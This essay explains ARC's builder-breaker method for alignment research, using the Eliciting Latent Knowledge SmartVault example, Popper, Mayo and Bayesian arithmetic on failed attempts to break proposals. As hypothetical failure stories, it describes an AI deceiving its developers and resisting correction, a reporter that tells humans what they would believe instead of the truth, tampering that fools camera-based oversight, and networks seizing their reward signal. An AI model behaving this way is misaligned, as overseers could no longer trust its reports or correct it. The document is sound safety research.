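# How alignment researchers judge progress when one failure story can sink a proposal

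## The game between a builder and a breaker

AI alignment is the study of how to train AI systems that do what their developers intend. Builder-breaker research is a way to do part of this work on paper. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method for training a safe system. Another, the breaker, looks for a plausible situation in which the method would produce a dangerous one. If the breaker finds one, the builder changes the method or drops it, and the two start again. One person often plays both parts.

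The approach owes most to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. (He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).) Christiano described the method in a 2021 post, *My research methodology*. In December of that year, ARC applied it to one problem in a long report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which presents the research as a game and works through several rounds.

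Christiano most wants to rule out egregious misalignment, his term for an AI system strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it. The term doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. A proposal must also be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than the unaligned method it would replace and performs about as well. Otherwise, developers might keep using the unsafe method because it takes less computation, even if a safe one existed.

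A failure story describes how a method could lead to a badly misaligned or uncompetitive system, and it must be consistent with everything the researchers know. It becomes a counterexample once it is specific enough to defeat the proposal, which requires a test case (a hypothetical world with the relevant details filled in) and a description of the bad behaviour that training would produce there. Researchers judge a method by its worst case, so it must work in every plausible situation, however unlikely. The Alignment Research Center says on its website that any plausible story of an eventual breakdown leaves its researchers unsatisfied with an algorithm, so they can reject most algorithms without implementing them.

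### The SmartVault

The report's running example is a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. The building has a camera and many actuators, which can stop even very sophisticated thieves when used in the right combination. The owner cannot work out the right combinations, so an AI system operates the building.

That system relies on a predictor, a learned model that predicts what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions, given the video so far. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and developers train a second model to imitate those judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model scores highest.

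The search selects action sequences by how the outcome looks on video. A sequence that keeps the thieves out can produce the same video, and so the same score, as one that lets the diamond be taken and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. The actions are too complicated for a person to follow. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may get around any set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against its own security system is already in a bad position.

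The predictor does contain the missing information, though. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone is going to tamper with the camera, then the tampering must be part of its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information, including facts that its human judges cannot see. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has no formal definition of what a model "knows", so it uses cases clear enough that nobody would argue about the word.

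The builder opens with the proposal most people would try first, which is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers cannot train it on hard cases, because nobody can supply reliable answers there. They train it instead on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder. That hope is reasonable, because the predictor's computation already captures what is going on, and translating that into human terms may well be the most natural way to answer.

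The breaker tests the proposal against a case in which the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

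In this world, the builder wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, checks which human value covers that position, and answers accordingly. But training could also produce the human simulator, which uses only the videos and the action sequence to predict what a human would conclude, and outputs that.

Why can't the training data tell them apart? Write $D$ for the set of training situations, $y(x)$ for the answer a human gives in situation $x$, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. Training looks for a reporter $R$ with a low total loss:

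$$L(R) = \sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(R(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

The human simulator outputs $y(x)$ by construction. The direct translator outputs the true answer, as far as the predictor has it, and the developers picked $D$ so that the humans would get the true answer too. Both reporters therefore output $y(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$, so their losses are equal and their outputs differ only outside $D$.

| Situation | In the training data? | Is the diamond there? | Human's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
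|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple plan stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief carries the diamond off in plain view | Yes | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tampers with the camera, clumsily and visibly, and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes the diamond behind tampering no human could detect | No | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The last row is the situation the developers wanted a reporter for. Human error makes the problem harder, because wherever a person mislabels a training case, the human simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets this complication aside, since the problem looks hard enough with perfect labels.

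They think it is unclear which of the two reporters gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss) would find. Under the worst-case rule, the possibility that it would find the human simulator is enough for the proposal to fail.

Researchers still use the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" outside the SmartVault example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying strictness, uses them to introduce its own problem.

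### Five moves and what follows them

The exchange above was a complete round but for the builder's last reply. The ELK report breaks a round into five moves:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it was to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker names a test case where that strategy could go wrong. Here the predictor and the humans used different Bayes nets.
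3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that test case, which was the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which was the human simulator.
5. The builder may contest the scenario, either by pressing for more detail until an inconsistency shows, or by arguing that training would find the wanted reporter after all.

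If the builder wins at move 5, the proposal stands for now and the breaker goes back to move 2 to look for another test case. If the breaker's scenario holds up, the builder goes back to move 1 and needs a new algorithm. According to a footnote in the report, the players often return to move 3 first, where the builder may revise the description of the desired reporter, perhaps with an idea taken from the breaker's bad one. They change the test case or the strategy only after that exchange has settled.

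Christiano and colleagues let the breaker's counterexample in the SmartVault round stand, although they agree that no real network reasons by inference in one tidy Bayes net. The builder could have raised that objection at move 5, but the scenario contains no contradiction and breaks no physical law. They expect a messy network to do something like this inference at least some of the time, and they think it would be strange for a method to work on realistic networks and fail on a simple one. The breaker also has to show that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and that the model knows better, which is easy with a stolen diamond. So the builder went back to move 1, first with richer training data and later with penalties meant to favour direct translation, and the breaker found an objection to each.

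*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay written in response to the report, treats the game as cooperative, so "winning" is a slightly misleading word. Both players want a plan that works. The breaker guards against accepting a bad plan, and the builder guards against rejecting a good one. The essay also warns against a common misreading of alignment research. Researchers usually claim only that the rewards alone cannot rule out a system trained by reward seizing control of its own reward signal, which is all a breaker needs to show. Someone who reads a lot of their work could come away thinking they are sure this will happen.

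### Why aim at the worst case

A researcher could instead run experiments to see which reporter present-day networks tend to learn. One reason not to start there is timing. A method that depends on people's ability to check an AI system's work might work until the system is roughly as capable as a human, then fail soon afterwards. Clear warnings might come only when the danger was close, leaving too little time to devise another method.

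The remaining argument is that this approach speeds up research. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. The worst-case rule also lets them use toy examples, because a method that must succeed everywhere must succeed in a small Bayes net, where it is easy to see what is happening. The ELK report even suggests that a worst-case algorithm, if one exists, might be easier to find than one that merely works in practice.

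*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* is an attempt to distinguish several other motives for assuming the worst. Sometimes an opponent is optimising against you and will search for any weakness, so even a rare one matters. Sometimes there is no opponent but most of the available outcomes are bad, and the task is to estimate what share is bad. Sometimes the aim is a general solution. Cryptographers study how two people can communicate privately when an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening, because a solution to that problem also covers every milder situation.

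The SmartVault example mixes these motives. Its search over action sequences effectively works against the human observers, because it selects whichever plan looks best, and one undetectable trick among billions of plans is enough to fool them. Gradient descent doesn't work against them in this way. It might find the direct translator nine times in ten, since nothing in the first round rules that out, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the system would want to know that number. The breaker's victory shows that the opening proposal is not the general solution ARC was looking for, but not that it would *probably* fail. After a long run of such counterexamples, it is easy to forget that they don't tell us how likely failure is.

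The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that researchers who follow this rule may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* makes a stronger objection, arguing that each time the players take a speculative danger as given and design around it, they rule out more solutions, until only a small set of contorted ones remains. Suppose developers take a network trained to imitate people and reward it for approaching a diamond. Whether it comes to pursue diamonds or its own reward signal depends on details of the network that experiments could help clarify today. A breaker who says "this might fail" can lead everyone to abandon the simple method before anyone runs those experiments.

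The essay's author answers that the builder is free to bring up such evidence, so the fault would lie in giving counterexamples too much weight. That seems right when the builder argues only that a method will probably work, which the essay explicitly allows. It is less convincing under ARC's worst-case rule, where showing that a failure story is unlikely is not enough. An experiment on current networks can show that much, but it will rarely make the story implausible for every network that someone might train later.

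### How the game was supposed to end

Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end in one of two ways. The builder might find a method that appears to solve ELK on paper and is therefore ready to test in practice, or the breaker might find a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of, so thoroughly that it undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem.

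What followed fits neither ending very well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer pursues most of the approaches in the report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Its researchers now try to estimate how a network will behave by analysing its internal computation instead of sampling its outputs, as one of them explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Christiano returned to run ARC in August 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

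Progress in this game is hard to judge because the builder and the breaker face such different tasks. A single failure story is enough to reject a proposal, but no amount of work by the builder can prove that no such story exists. If a proposal survives, that means only that nobody has found a counterexample so far. After ten rounds that produced ten proposals and ten counterexamples, what does a researcher know that they didn't know after the first?

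## What each side has to show

The builder and the breaker are arguing over one sentence: "This method has no plausible failure story." The builder wants it to be true, and the breaker tries to show that it is false. Write $W$ for the set of plausible test cases and $T(w)$ for the set of reporters that training might produce in test case $w$, as far as anyone can tell. The builder's claim covers all of them:

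$$\forall w \in W,\ \forall R \in T(w):\ R \text{ is acceptable}$$

The breaker's claim is the negation:

$$\exists w \in W,\ \exists R \in T(w):\ R \text{ is not acceptable}$$

In the SmartVault round, $w$ was the world with two different Bayes nets and $R$ was the human simulator. The breaker needs only one such pair, and only has to show that nobody can rule out training producing the bad reporter, not that it would. The builder has to exclude every bad reporter in every plausible test case, and nobody has a list of those.

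A breaker still has to describe a specific failure, including which test case, which reporter and which wrong answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because not seeing one here doesn't rule them out elsewhere. "This method will go wrong somehow" has the same form, and a builder could answer a hundred specific worries without disproving it.

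### How far Popper's argument carries over

Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on the same asymmetry. Scientific laws are universal claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". One such machine would refute the law, but no number of machines that run down would verify it. Popper wrote that a theory that survives severe tests has "proved its mettle", though a later test may still overthrow it. He called science a game without end, and thought that anyone who declares a theory finally verified has retired from it.

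Popper thought practice was messier than this logic. Defenders of a theory can always say that the measurements are unreliable, or that the discrepancy will disappear once people understand more. Defenders of Newtonian mechanics said both against Einstein. Popper would give up a theory only over a reproducible effect, described by a hypothesis that had itself passed tests, and not over a few stray observations. Even then, scientists have to decide to accept some report of the form "There is an X at Y". Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which follows from rules and evidence but which a later court can overturn.

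The jury comparison fits the breaker's story fairly well. Nobody has observed a SmartVault losing its diamond, so players who accept a counterexample are judging that it could happen, and they may change their minds later. If researchers learn something about training that rules out the story, the proposal it defeated can be considered again.

In another respect ARC is much harsher than Popper. He gave no weight to a one-time event that nobody could reproduce, whereas ARC will reject a method over an event that is improbable and may never happen. Other researchers can reproduce the reasoning by checking that each step of the story follows. This is a weaker check than repeating an experiment, because people who share an intuition about neural networks may all find a story plausible and be wrong.

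A mathematical counterexample, like a failure story, doesn't have to happen. But a mathematician can specify a graph completely, so anyone can check it. Christiano concedes that nobody can do this for a story about the world, because too much is going on in it, and that traditional theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He considers this mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims about computer security should also develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Security researchers have an advantage because they can often run the attack and see whether it works.

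### What the breaker has to show

In ELK, the breaker needs more than a wrong answer from the reporter to defeat a proposal. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue for three things.

The model must have understood the question. It meets this requirement if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A model that can do this for "diamond" and "still in the room" knows enough to understand "Is the diamond still in the room?"

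Its answer must also be unambiguously wrong. This usually requires a concrete question and a central example rather than a borderline one. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, it's less clear whether they have stolen it, so a breaker shouldn't use that case as a counterexample. The people involved don't need to understand how the theft happened, only what it means for the diamond to be gone.

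Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. If a trick also fools the predictor, the direct translator would give the wrong answer too, so the breaker hasn't found a case of a model withholding what it knows.

The breaker needs only cases in which the right answer is obvious, not a precise account of how the predictor's concepts should translate into human ones. Christiano and colleagues have no such account themselves, nor can they say precisely why a correct translation should exist. They would consider it a very promising step if a builder found a strategy whose only remaining failures were debatable.

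A footnote to the ELK report excludes a different sort of counterexample. Training data never settle what a reporter does outside the data, so a breaker could always propose one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Such a reporter could fit the data perfectly, and if it counted as a counterexample, it would defeat every proposal that relies on generalising from examples. Christiano and colleagues avoid these cases because they think realistic regularization (techniques, such as stopping training early, that discourage needlessly odd solutions) would deal with them. The human simulator is a more serious candidate because it copies the process that produced the labels.

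Christiano and colleagues leave out the banana reporter because they don't expect training to produce it, not because it contains a contradiction. This exclusion is sensible, but it means that "plausible" must mean more than "free of contradictions", and that deciding which stories count already involves some judgement about what training is likely to do.

The breaker also has to supply detail on demand. A round usually starts with a loose idea, such as labelling only the data that people are confident about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy of that type at once. If this is hard, the builder fills in more of the strategy, which gives the breaker more to attack. The players rarely need to be fully precise to agree on who will win. But each should be able to be, just as a mathematician who writes an informal proof expects that someone could formalise it. If the breaker tries to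 make a vague counterexample precise and fails, the players trusted their intuitions too much. In one appendix, Christiano and colleagues go unusually far and construct a detailed test case from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules.

### Which answers count

Besides the two replies at move 5, the builder can object that the breaker's toy model omits something important, such as some aspect of how people learn, and demand a test case that includes it.

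Christiano also lets a builder answer a failure story by adding an assumption about the world and throwing out the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that if an unaligned AI could use some strategy to gain lasting influence, people with comparable aligned AI could use it too. But a builder could rescue any proposal by assuming that it works. Popper faced the same problem with scientists who save a theory by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, and proposed accepting one only if the theory then rules out more than it did before. He approved of Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from occupying the same state, but not of the contraction hypothesis of Fitzgerald and Lorentz, which he thought merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. By this standard, "training never finds human simulators"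 is a poor assumption for the SmartVault's builder to make, because it only restates what the builder needed to show.

The builder cannot defend a strategy by saying that the breaker's story is unlikely. The strategy must work even if the predictor behaves as the breaker describes, "regardless of how likely that is". Christiano and colleagues say they accept "weird" counterexamples, which they consider plausible but improbable.

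Some of the breaker's counterexamples are very hard to answer under these rules. In one round, the builder proposes that AI assistants do science and teach people what the predictor knows, so that people can label the difficult cases correctly. The breaker replies that gradient descent may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than science. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, teaching people everything the SmartVault's AI knows could take much more computation than training that AI, and the method would not be competitive.

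The builder could win by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accept that as a valid move, but they don't see how a builder would make the argument. They also don't see how to catch the breaker in a contradiction if the breaker answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some fact in a particular way. Those answers are consistent because they contain so little detail. The breaker therefore wins the round without having to settle the factual question of whether science could keep up with gradient descent. The duty to add detail constrains a breaker who describes a mechanism much more than one who only denies that something is possible.

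### A story that failed and came back

In 2021 Christiano worked through a failure story for a proposal called imitative generalization, and the story turned out to be inconsistent. Ordinarily, gradient descent searches for whatever model best predicts the videos. Under this proposal, developers search only among models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and choose one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the videos. They hope the person can also use it to work out whether someone has hacked the camera.

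In Christiano's failure story, the best model describes the world atom by atom. It predicts what people do by simulating the atoms they are made of, and it reads the video directly off the simulated computer that stores it. At no point does it need to specify which atoms make up a diamond. Write $z$ for the atomic description, $h$ for additional statements connecting atoms with diamonds and thieves, and $D$ for the videos. The search looks for the description with the highest score, which for $z$ is

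$$\text{score}(z) = \log P(z) + \log P(D \mid z)$$

The first term measures how plausible the person finds the description, and the second measures how well it predicts the videos. Adding $h$ doesn't change the second term, because the atoms already determine the video, so $P(D \mid z, h) = P(D \mid z)$. But it lowers the first, because a description that makes more claims is less likely to be true, so $P(z, h) < P(z)$. The search therefore leaves $h$ out, and the person can predict every frame of the video without being able to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

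When Christiano examined the details, he found that the story was impossible, so under the rules the builder had won. The computer running the simulation is part of the world. To simulate the world atom by atom, it would have to simulate itself and the simulation it was running, which no computer can do.

That defense failed because the model doesn't have to go all the way down to atoms to cause the problem. It must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still use concepts that are finer than ours, or that are simple but alien to us. In either case, $h$ still makes the description less plausible without improving its predictions. Christiano concluded that something like this could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization. The ELK report, published later that year, raises much the same objection to the method, since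 the best Bayes net may have no node for anything as familiar as a diamond.

Repairing the failure story is less suspect than adding exceptions to a universal law. Exceptions make the law rule out less, and Popper was right to be suspicious of them. The breaker claims only that a failing case exists, so loosening the description of that case makes the claim more likely to be true. There are far more possible models with unfamiliar concepts than models made of atoms. The argument doesn't need the atoms, since it depends only on $h$ adding nothing to the predictions. But the repaired story has less detail, so a builder has less to check for contradictions. The builder can reasonably ask for a new example as specific as the first, and the breaker should have to produce one.

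### Why the builder has the harder job

Three premises support putting most of the burden on the builder, but they don't all support the same rule.

The first is that wrongly calling a method safe does more harm than wrongly calling it unsafe. Abram Demski argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that AI safety needs unusual rigour because it is easy to imagine a failure so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. He compares it to asking someone with no training to design a bridge by tomorrow. That person should probably not hand in a design.

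Suppose that accepting an unsafe method costs $L$, rejecting a safe one costs $l$, and the method is unsafe with probability $p$. Rejecting it is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)\,l$, which means when

$$p > \frac{l}{L + l}$$

If $L$ is a thousand times $l$, the threshold is about 0.1%, which is demanding but not zero. The premise also applies best to decisions about deployment. When researchers abandon a method that is still on paper, nobody was about to deploy it, and they risk losing a line of research that might have worked.

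The second premise is that warnings may come late, when there is little time left to find another method. If so, developers can't rely on experience to judge whether $p$ is above or below the threshold, since a method could work well on every system they have tested and fail on the next. Alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn about later systems from present-day ones, and the weight this premise deserves depends on the answer.

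The third is that a breaker can produce a failure story in an afternoon, while a builder who had to prove the universal claim might never finish. In practice, the builder only has to answer specific failure stories that the breaker has already offered, so the builder's burden is much lighter than the logical form suggests.

Together, these premises make a good case for requiring the builder to answer any specific story that has a non-negligible chance of coming true. They don't justify rejecting a method over a story that everyone agrees has a one-in-a-billion chance. To justify that, ARC has to rely on its other reason for the worst-case rule, the hope that the rule speeds up research by allowing simple test cases. That may be a good reason, but it is a claim about how to do research, and it could be wrong even if AI is as dangerous as ARC fears.

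### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, wrote the comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that warned about contorted solutions. He thinks players who keep designing around speculative dangers confuse two decisions. If developers had to commit to a scheme tomorrow, they should add up the current probabilities. But a researcher deciding whether an approach deserves more work can reduce the uncertainty first.

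Turner gives the example of a network that developers reward for approaching a diamond. He would like people to ask which training conditions would lead it to pursue the reward itself, but he often hears instead that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) obviously won't work. He suspects that if the first updates attach to the network's concept of a diamond, later training will do little to build up a circuit that models the training process. To investigate this, he proposed taking a network trained to imitate people, finding the concepts it initially uses to make decisions, and watching how training by reward connects to them.

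Computer security offers some support for Turner's worry about contorted solutions. Cormac Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the same asymmetry as the builder and the breaker, since people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. So no observation can refute a claim that some precaution is *necessary*, because that would require observing that a system without the precaution is secure. People can therefore add precautions when they discover new attacks but can never use evidence to show that one is unnecessary.

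Herley shows how this can leave people with no options at all. Let $S_i$ be the set of systems that are safe against attack $i$, and let $X_i$ be the systems that use some precaution known to stop it. The precaution is sufficient, so $X_i \subset S_i$, but other precautions might work too. If people come to believe that each one is necessary, they will consider only systems that use them all:

$$X_1 \cap X_2 \cap \dots \cap X_n$$

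This set can be empty even when some system is safe against every attack. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account, which is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. Someone who follows it for 100 accounts with strong random passwords has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as learning the first 1,362 places of π. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

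A builder can make the same mistake by treating each past fix as a requirement for every future proposal. Christiano and colleagues are fairly careful about this. They don't claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI, and they say only that a solution to ELK will *probably* have to cope with the difficulties in the Bayes net case. Unlike Herley's security advice, the game also lets a builder remove a requirement, but under the worst-case rule the builder must show that the story behind it is impossible.

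Demski answers that the players don't have to adopt the worst-case rule. A builder can claim that a method will *probably* work, provided they state their assumptions and how likely those are. The breaker then looks for plausible cases where an assumption is false, or for cases that satisfy every assumption and still end badly. Suppose the builder's argument needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, and the breaker objects that they might all come up tails. The builder can ignore that possibility if there are billions of coins, but with ten coins its chance is $1/1024$, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe.

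Demski adds that the probability of a single story can be misleading, because one story may make it obvious that the breaker could tell many more like it. If a builder can tolerate a 1% chance of failure, one story with a 0.1% chance is within that limit, but thirty mutually exclusive stories with the same chance add up to 3%.

He also sees the game as a search through a tree of possible approaches. A counterexample makes one branch look less promising, so the players examine others first and return to it if those turn out worse. On this view, Turner has identified a bad habit of treating every counterexample as decisive. Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and agreed with Demski that his own main point was that experiments can settle some of what the players argue about.

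Demski's version seems better for deciding what to work on. It lets a researcher keep studying a simple method after someone has described a way it might fail, which is what Turner wanted. But the builder and the breaker have to agree on how likely a failure story is, and they may have very little to base that on for systems that nobody has built. ARC's rule avoids this problem by ignoring the probabilities.

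Demski and Turner still disagree about how much experiments can settle. Demski admits to a bias against experimental evidence, because he doesn't see how to extend today's observations to highly capable systems with much confidence. He thinks Turner may be right about small networks. But he argues that some part of a large enough network may already implement the unwanted goal alongside the wanted one at random initialization, so training has to actively favour the wanted goal.

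Turner pointed out that this argument would count against any loss function, even a perfect one, and he doubted that Demski believed that. (Demski does expect that developers will need loss functions that depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs.) Turner granted that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute an argument, but he thought this one was wrong because the first few updates could strengthen any of an enormous range of motivations, and he saw no reason to single out the one about the training process. This is a serious reply if the builder is claiming only that a method will probably work. It wouldn't help a builder under ARC's rule, because the unwanted motivation would still be possible.

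## What it means that nobody has broken a proposal yet

In 2021, Christiano hoped at best for convincing arguments that a training method is safe, plus some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story. He never expected a proof. How strongly those years support a proposal depends on whether the people searching would have found a flaw if there had been one.

### When a failed search is evidence

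If you look for your keys in a small, tidy drawer and don't see them, they almost certainly aren't there, but they could still be in a dark garage you only glanced into. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, quantifies this difference.

Let $f$ be the probability, before anyone starts looking, that a proposal has a flaw, meaning that a counterexample to it exists. Let $d$ be the chance that one attempt finds the flaw if there is one. A flawed proposal survives $n$ independent attempts with probability $(1-d)^n$. A sound one always survives, as long as the breakers never accept a bad counterexample. The probability of a flaw after $n$ failed attempts is therefore

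$$P(\text{flaw} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{f(1-d)^n}{f(1-d)^n + 1 - f}$$

Suppose a proposal has a 95% chance of having a flaw ($f = 0.95$), and each attempt to break it has a 30% chance of finding a flaw if there is one ($d = 0.3$). These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured either, but a high $f$ seems reasonable when most proposals have been broken. After five failed attempts, the probability of a flaw falls from 95% to about 76%, and after ten, to about 35%.

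The result depends heavily on $d$. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, ten failed attempts lower the probability of a flaw to about 92%, and it takes about seventy to reach 35%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If ten breakers all try the same idea, they have in effect made one attempt, which leaves the probability at about 93% even with $d = 0.3$. It is therefore hard to interpret a report that ten people found no flaw without knowing what they tried.

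The result also depends on the starting value of $f$. With $d = 0.3$, a researcher who starts at $f = 0.5$ instead of 0.95 will be at about 3% after ten failed attempts. Two researchers who agree about everything the breakers did can therefore reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Flaws that everyone misses

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Software engineers have good evidence against a similar assumption, that separately written versions of a program fail independently. For some critical systems, separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs and can cover for each other. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reviewed experiments on this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and concluded that it improves reliability, but by much less than it would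 if the versions failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also see clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

Versions written by different teams tend to fail together partly because the teams make similar mistakes. But the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

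Breakers have the same problem, because a flaw that one breaker misses is probably hard to see, and the next breaker will probably miss it too. Suppose that half of all possible flaws are easy, with a 50% chance of discovery per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but the probability of a flaw falls much more slowly with each failed attempt. The problem is worse if some flaws are invisible to every breaker in the group. The figures below are illustrative and all start from $f = 0.95$.

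| Failed attempts | Every flaw has a 30% chance of discovery | Half have a 50% chance, half 10% | 20% are invisible, the rest have a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 76% | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 77% | 81% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 54% | 79% |
| 50 | about 0% | 5% | 79% |

In the last column the probability never drops below about 79%, however long the search goes on. Write $u$ for the share of invisible flaws. A flawed proposal then survives with probability $u + (1-u)(1-d)^n$, which approaches $u$ instead of zero, so the probability of a flaw approaches

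$$\frac{fu}{fu + 1 - f} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05} \approx 0.79$$

Getting past this limit requires someone who can see flaws the original group can't. After the group has failed ten times to break the proposal, five more failed attempts by the same people would lower the probability that it is flawed from 81% to just under 80%. Five failed attempts by outsiders would lower it to about 42%, if each attempt had a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, including those the original group can't see.

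Nobody knows how large $u$ is for alignment proposals. It could easily be more than 20%, because the breakers are a small group who read the same posts and reason about the same toy models. They would all miss a flaw that appears only in networks unlike those models.

Even when a search can reach every flaw, it tends to find the easy ones first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a military-style command and control system, whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. After the 40th failure, the expected running time before the next one was about 289 units. After the 130th it was about 1,054, less than a fourfold improvement for almost twelve times as much total testing. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

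A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could do any amount of damage. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to gain confidence in a repaired program is to run it for a long time again. A builder who revises a proposal after a counterexample is in a similar position, because the breakers' earlier failed attempts were against a different proposal.

### Whether the test could have found the flaw

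The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around what a test would have detected. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls such a test severe. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, gives the minimum version of the idea, which is that a conjecture hasn't passed a severe test if people kept it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

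Mayo developed this mainly for statistics, where one can often calculate how frequently a test goes wrong. Applying it to arguments on paper is a stretch, but the survival formula suggests how. If the hypothesis is "this proposal has no flaw" and the test is $n$ independent attempts to break it, the chance that the test would have exposed a flaw is

$$1 - (1-d)^n$$

Suppose a proposal has a flaw, and each independent attempt to break it has probability $d$ of finding that flaw. With $d = 0.3$, the chance that at least one attempt finds it is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. With $d = 0.05$, the chance is only 40% after ten. If 20% of flaws are ones that no attempt would find, the chance can never exceed 80%, however many attempts are made.

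Ten attempts with $d = 0.3$ have a 97% chance of catching a flaw if there is one, yet after all ten fail, the probability that the proposal is flawed is still 35%. These figures are consistent because severity, in Mayo's sense, measures how well people have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Severity is also easier to estimate here, because it depends on $d$, which researchers could at least begin to measure, whereas $f$ is mostly guesswork. They could give breakers proposals with flaws that are known to the researchers but not to the breakers, and count how many the breakers find. But someone deciding whether to rely on a method also has to consider how probable a flaw is, so it seems best to report both.

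Mayo also rejects the idea, which some people read into Popper, that a sincere effort to find flaws is enough. A breaker can try hard and still have no chance of succeeding. An attempt can also be recorded when the breaker barely tried. Willison (2026) quoted prompts from researchers at Anthropic who were using a language model to look for weaknesses in encryption methods. One researcher complained that models tend to think such a problem is impossible, "so they don't try". People give up on famously hard problems for the same reason, and a log of ten failed attempts of that kind would be worthless as evidence.

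She also warns against comparing too few alternatives. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and is compatible with "90% of swans are white", so the second claim does infinitely better than the first. But that doesn't show that 90% of swans are white, because nobody has ruled out 30% or 60%. An ELK builder makes a similar mistake by concluding that training will produce the direct translator after showing only that it won't produce a human simulator. There may be many other bad reporters that nobody has described.

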